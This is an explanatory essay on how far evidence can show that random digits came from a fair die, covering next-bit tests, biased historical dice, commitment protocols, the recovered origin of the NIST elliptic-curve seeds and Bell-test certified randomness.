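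Suppose a program accepts 95 per cent of truly random strings of 100 bits but only 85 per cent of a generator's strings. If we then replace the bits in the generator's strings with coin tosses, one place at a time from the end, the acceptance rate will rise by ten percentage points over the 100 replacements. At least one replacement must therefore raise it by 0.1 points or more. At that place, the program accepts strings at different rates depending on whether the bit comes from the generator or a coin toss, and this difference can be used to predict the generator's bit from the earlier ones at least 50.1 per cent of the time. A generator that fails some other test in this way therefore fails the next-bit test too, even though the predictions are only slightly better than guessing.

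Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but which no efficient program can reliably reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, because recovering the primes from the product seems hard for ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer could do it. Liu and Pass (2020) call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. According to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), many central conjectures about computation are claims that no efficient procedure exists for some task. Such claims are difficult to prove because the proof has to cover procedures that nobody has thought of.

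Liu and Pass showed that this problem is closely tied to Kolmogorov's definition. They consider the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a set time. An observer can always calculate this length by running every short program up to the time limit, but this takes far too long. If a fast method gave the right answer for nearly all strings, an observer could use it to expose pseudorandom lists, because they have short, fast programs but genuine lists almost never do. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when every efficient method gets at least a certain share of strings wrong. The share may shrink as the strings grow longer, but not too quickly.

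If one-way functions don't exist, observers could in principle detect the output of any efficient generator. That wouldn't help them detect a forger who copies old die rolls, because the argument about copying doesn't depend on what computers can do.

### Why more digits do not remove the doubt

More digits don't help an observer decide between a fair die and copying, because both explanations predict every possible digit equally well. Most other doubts about evidence shrink as evidence of the same kind accumulates. We still learn about the past from photographs and witnesses, even though people fake photographs and witnesses lie. Suppose the alternative to a fair die is a loaded one that gives a 6 a fifth of the time and the other five faces equally often. About 1,300 rolls of a fair die typically give odds of 100 to 1 against this loaded die, and about 3,800 give a million to 1. An observer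 can make slow progress even in the hardest cases in the previous section, where a coin's bias is unknown or changing.

An observer doesn't always have good reason to suspect copying. If a friend has nothing to gain, the observer might start with 95 per cent for a fair die, 4.9 per cent for naive invention and 0.1 per cent for copying. The observer's confidence in a fair die can then rise to at most 99.9 per cent. It can get that high only because the observer already thought copying very unlikely, and that judgement came from knowledge of the friend and not from the digits.

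Eagle reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who reasons from the digits alone has to infer that a list is random because it looks random, and then that chance produced it, and either inference can be wrong. Eagle considers it generally safer to examine the physical process, which an observer can do when a procedure adds evidence about the source of the rolls.

A list can still be strong evidence against naive invention. In the first example, naive invention started with a probability of 45 per cent. After a typical genuine list of 115 rolls, the number of repetitions alone reduces this to 0.8 per cent, and copying becomes about eleven times as likely as naive invention. Asking for a few hundred rolls instead of twenty therefore makes it much harder to invent a convincing list on the spot, but it barely hinders a forger who uses a random-number app.

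## What evidence beyond the digits can show that a fair die was rolled?

An observer who watches the die land can tell whether the digits came from the die or were copied from a random-number app. The observer couldn't tell this from the digits alone, because both sources produce similar sequences.

A witness's report helps for the same reason. In an example from the previous section, the digits ruled out naive invention, but the odds favouring a real die over copying stayed at only 10 to 1, however many rolls followed. If a witness would confirm 95 per cent of real rolls and 5 per cent of faked ones, a confirmation multiplies those odds by 19 and raises the probability of a real roll from 91 to 99.5 per cent.

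An observer who relies on a witness has to trust that witness, and a thrower skilled at sleight of hand can fool them both. Even an honest throw in plain sight doesn't show that the die was fair.

### Real dice are not quite fair

The biologist Frank Weldon threw 12 dice 26,306 times and counted the 5s and 6s. He reported the results to the scientist Francis Galton in a letter of 2 February 1894, according to the notes to the data set *WeldonDice*. Fair dice would show a 5 or a 6 a third of the time, or about 105,224 times. Weldon counted 106,602, or 33.77 per cent.

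In 1900 the statistician Karl Pearson used these figures in the paper that introduced the chi-square test. He compared how many throws had no 5s or 6s, how many had one, and so on, with the numbers expected from fair dice. Fair dice would produce a fit this bad only about once in 62,500 experiments. According to lecture slides from the University of Chicago, Pearson's explanation was that makers of cheap dice hollow out the pips, so the face with six pips is lighter than the opposite face, which has one, and tends to land on top.

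The bias is far too small to matter in a short list. Fives and sixes would come up an average of 6.75 times in twenty rolls of Weldon's dice, compared with 6.67 for fair dice. An observer would need about 90,000 rolls to have a four-in-five chance of detecting such a bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

In 2009 Zacariah Labby repeated Weldon's dice experiment at Chicago with a homemade machine that threw the dice and photographed them about every 20 seconds. Unlike Weldon, he counted every face. Larsen (2010) notes in *Weldon's Dice Experiment, New Editors, and Much More* that Labby's article was the first in the statistics magazine *CHANCE* to come with an online film.

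| Face | Labby's count | Difference from a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,222 | +610 |
| 2 | 52,118 | −494 |
| 3 | 52,465 | −147 |
| 4 | 52,338 | −274 |
| 5 | 52,244 | −368 |
| 6 | 53,285 | +673 |

The total for 5s and 6s was unremarkable, since fair dice would miss the expected number by at least as much about a quarter of the time. But fair dice would give six counts as uneven as these only about once in 6,400 experiments. Hollow pips can't explain the unevenness, because they should make 1s rarer. Labby measured his dice and found that they were slightly shorter between the 1 and the 6 than in the other two directions, so those two faces came up more often.

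An observer who trusts the thrower completely may still be watching an unfair die. Testing the die beforehand can rule out heavy loading, but that doesn't help if someone swaps the die afterwards.

### Rolling together

Two people who distrust each other's dice can each contribute a digit and add the two modulo 6. The result is fair as long as at least one of the digits is fair and independent of the other.

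To prove this, let X be the fair digit and Y the other one, which may be as biased as we like. For each value y, exactly one face of the fair die brings the total to a given result k. Call that face k − y, again modulo 6. Because the digits are independent, their probabilities multiply, and

P(X + Y = k) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(X = k − y) = Σ P(Y = y) × 1/6 = 1/6.

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the values of Y add up to 1. Even if one player always says 3, the total is as unpredictable as the other player's die, so each player needs to trust only their own die.

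The proof fails if one player can hear the other's digit before choosing. Someone who wants a total of 6 and hears a 4 will say 2. Both players must therefore fix their digits before either can learn the other's. This is easy with a trusted third party. Harvey Mudd College's *CS181A Notes #7 Miscellaneous Protocols* describe the method for single bits, in which both players send their bits to the third party, who announces the exclusive-or.

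Without such a person, a sealed envelope is enough. In the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Bob writes down his bit and seals it in an envelope, Alice announces hers, and they open the envelope and combine the two bits. Bob can't change his bit after hearing Alice's, and Alice has to choose hers without knowing Bob's. The same procedure works for die rolls.

Bob still has one advantage, because he knows the result before he opens the envelope. If he wants a 6 and can get away once with "losing" the envelope and starting again, his chance of success rises from 1/6 to

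1/6 + 5/6 × 1/6 = 31 per cent.

The players should agree beforehand that anyone who refuses to open an envelope loses.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, the computer scientist Manuel Blum (1981) gives a substitute for the envelope that works at a distance. He imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin by phone to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice flip the coin and tell him he has lost.

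The course notes from Harvey Mudd College credit one solution to Blum and Michael Rabin. Alice multiplies two large primes and tells Bob the product N. In a common version of the remaining steps, Bob secretly picks a number, squares it, and tells Alice the remainder after division by N. Four numbers below N have squares that leave that remainder, and they form two pairs, each adding up to N. Alice can find all four because she knows the primes, but she can't tell which pair contains Bob's number. She names one of the four and wins if it belongs to Bob's pair.

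For example, let N = 3 × 7 = 21 and let Bob pick 2. He tells Alice the remainder 4. The numbers 2, 19, 5 and 16 all have squares that leave a remainder of 4, and the pairs are 2 with 19 and 5 with 16. If Alice names 19, she wins. If she names 5, Bob has numbers from both pairs and can use them to find her primes:

5² − 2² = (5 − 2) × (5 + 2) = 3 × 7.

With larger numbers, each bracket shares one prime with N, and Bob can extract it easily. He names the primes to prove that he won. If Alice names a number from Bob's own pair, he learns nothing new and can't factor N, so he can't falsely claim to have won. Alice reveals the primes at the end so Bob can check that she chose N properly.

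This procedure requires players to trust that factoring a large number is hard, rather than trust each other. For dice, players can instead use a *hash function*, a rule that turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. Each player adds a long random string to a digit, publishes the hash of the result, and reveals the digit later. Without the random string, the opponent could hash all six possible digits and see which one matches. With it, the hash hides the digit, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find a different digit and string with the same hash.

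A joint roll convinces only the people who take part. A bystander has to trust that at least one of the players was honest, since two players who cooperate can choose every digit in advance. The procedure also produces a new list, so it can't show that the twenty digits someone had already written down came from a fair die.

### Numbers that anyone can check and someone can still choose

People who rely on a published number usually had no part in choosing it. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of *elliptic curves*, equations used in digital signatures and encryption. Five of them have the form

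y² = x³ − 3x + b,

calculated modulo a large prime. According to Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, nearly any value of b should be secure as far as anyone knows, but somebody who knew of a secret weakness might choose a value that had it.

The standard seemed to prevent this by deriving b from the hash of a published *seed*, because nobody could choose b first and work backwards to a seed. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain where they came from. Cook points out that suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

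Some standards describe curves like these as "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team, a group of cryptographers, calls the term deceptive because checking such a curve verifies only the hash, and a seed chosen without any randomness would pass too. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), the team's satirical guide for saboteurs, describes how to exploit this. The saboteur tries seeds until one produces a curve that passes every public security check but has the secret weakness, then publishes that seed as though it were the first to pass the checks.

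The team had no secret weakness to exploit, so it looked for curves whose b begins with BADA55EC in hexadecimal (base 16, which uses the letters A to F as digits). One value in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, begins this way. The team generated about 2⁵⁰ curves in two days on 41 graphics processors and found three with this prefix that also met all the standard security criteria.

The same trick would work for dice. A forger could make up a list of twenty rolls, search for a seed that hashes to it, and then announce that the rolls came from that seed, which anyone could confirm. There are only about three times as many lists of twenty rolls as there were curves in the team's search. If hashing a seed into rolls takes no longer than each curve did, about 20 days on the same machines would give him a 95 per cent chance of finding a seed for any list he chose.

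Requiring an innocent-looking seed, such as the digits of a famous constant, reduces the room for choice but still leaves enough to rig the result. The BADA55 Research Team's *New VPR curves* (2015) describes a curve derived from cos(1) and gives a plausible reason for every step. When a critic objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary constant, the team produced another curve from e. Each curve has a coefficient containing BADA55, which happens by chance in about one curve in 131,000. The team had generated about a million curves by varying the constants and other details, and kept the ones it wanted.

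A forger can exploit the same freedom by handing over the best of ten old lists of rolls. An observer judging a number that someone else picked needs to know how many alternatives that person could have tried.

### How the seeds' origin came to light

Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly generated the seeds, remembered hashing a humorous English sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words and the procedure. He died in early 2023. Later that year, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, describing the problem as a historical password-cracking challenge. Searchers tried many sentences without success.

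In October 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic claimed the reward. According to Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, an internal version of the company's AI model Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator in a 1990s standard library for the C programming language, and it looked for traces of one. In some related seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was 0, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. The generator returns only 31 bits at a time, which would explain the zeros.

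This generator keeps a 48-bit number. At each step it multiplies the number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 bits. Each step is as easy to reverse as to compute, so once Claude had reconstructed the number behind a seed, it could step back to the start of the sequence. All ten seeds for this type of curve, five from NIST and five from another standard, led back to clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998.

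Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by reimplementing the procedure in a new program. For the curve P-256, the program starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 (UTC), draws 20 bytes at a time, and tries each group as a seed. The 1,842nd group is the published seed.

The match could not plausibly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, each a possible starting time. If we allow the first 16 usable seeds from each, the procedure could have produced about a billion seeds. The chance that a random 160-bit seed would match one of them is about 1 in 10³⁹.

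People had studied the seeds for years without learning who or what had chosen them. The clue about the zeros also came from the digits, but the conclusive evidence was a procedure that anyone could run to regenerate the published seeds. It also showed that Solinas's recollection was wrong, though he had apparently offered it in good faith.

The discovery removed suspicion by showing that the seeds were less random than people had hoped. Because the seeds came from a fixed rule and a clock, the NSA had few alternatives. According to Valsorda, even someone free to pick any second in those two years would have had barely 30 bits of choice, while a sabotage method that Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described needed 70. The same discovery about a list of supposed die rolls would be damning, because a match with the output of a generator started from the clock would prove that no die was involved.

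Some doubt remains, because the same procedure also gives about as many usable seeds that NIST never published, and nobody knows why the program skipped them. Someone choosing among a billion curves could also have found one with a weakness that only one curve in a million has. Valsorda notes, however, that the necessary calculations were still at the limit of what was possible in 1997. He also cites an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that outside researchers would probably have found such a weakness by now. That argument is about cryptography, and the origin of the seeds can't show whether it is right.

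### A game that predetermined answers cannot win often enough

Quantum physics offers a different kind of evidence. In a *Bell test*, named after the physicist John Bell, the behaviour of two devices can show that nobody could have known their outputs in advance. We can describe the test as a game.

A referee sends each of two devices a question, 0 or 1, chosen at random. Each device answers 0 or 1 without knowing the other's question. The devices win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case they win only if their answers differ.

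Suppose the devices have fixed their answers in advance. Let a₀ and a₁ be the first device's answers to questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the second device's. To win every time, they need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. At most three of the four conditions can hold together, so the devices win at most 75 per cent of the time. Choosing a different plan for each round doesn't help, because every plan has this limit.

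Devices that share *entangled* particles, whose measured properties are linked in a way that no earlier agreement can reproduce, can win up to 85.4 per cent of rounds. If a pair of devices reliably wins more than 75 per cent without communicating, no list of their answers can have existed beforehand, even one held by the manufacturer. A forger who loads the devices with copied digits will therefore fail the test, however good the digits are.

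The win rate also limits how well an outsider can guess. If the devices win a share w of rounds, let S = 8w − 4. Someone who knows the question and everything about how the devices work can guess one device's answer correctly with a probability of at most

½ + ½√(2 − S²/4).

At a win rate of 75 per cent, S is 2 and the limit is 1, so the answers could be completely predictable. At 85.4 per cent, S is 2√2 and the limit is ½, so the answers are as hard to predict as the toss of a fair coin.

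Pironio and colleagues put this idea into practice in 2010, in *Random numbers certified by Bell's theorem*, using two entangled atoms about a metre apart. Over roughly a month they completed 3,016 rounds and won about 80 per cent of them. By the formula, an outsider could have guessed each answer correctly at most 87 per cent of the time. After allowing for the possibility that the devices had been lucky, the researchers could certify 42 new random bits with 99 per cent confidence, enough for about 16 rolls of a die.

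### What the certificate assumes

The referee's questions must be unpredictable, because the devices could win every round with prepared answers if the questions were known in advance. The experimenters therefore need some randomness before they can certify more. The 2010 experiment used two random bits per round to choose the questions, far more in total than it certified. The devices must also be unable to exchange signals during a round. The two atoms' containers were a metre apart, too close for distance alone to guarantee this, so Pironio and colleagues had to assume that nothing passed between them.

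A public service that the University of Colorado Boulder and NIST launched in 2025 relies less on that assumption. It sends entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart, and each station records its result before a signal from the other could arrive, even at the speed of light. Kavuri and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage*, report that the service succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days, producing 512 random bits with each success. Several organisations keep linked records of the process, so none can alter a result later without the others noticing.

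Two people who distrust each other could use such a service instead of a die. Before the service publishes the bits, they must agree on which future set to use and how to convert it into rolls. For example, they could read three bits at a time as a number from 0 to 7 and discard 0 and 7, which would give about 128 rolls from 512 bits. Without this agreement, either of them could try different sets and conversion rules until they got a list they liked, as the BADA55 team did with curves.

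Anyone checking the certificate would still have to trust that the stations are where the operators say, that the equipment doesn't leak answers, and that the records describe a real experiment. The certificate depends on the questions, the answers and their timing, none of which appears in the final 512 bits. Without those records, a reader has only a string that 512 fair coin tosses were just as likely to produce.
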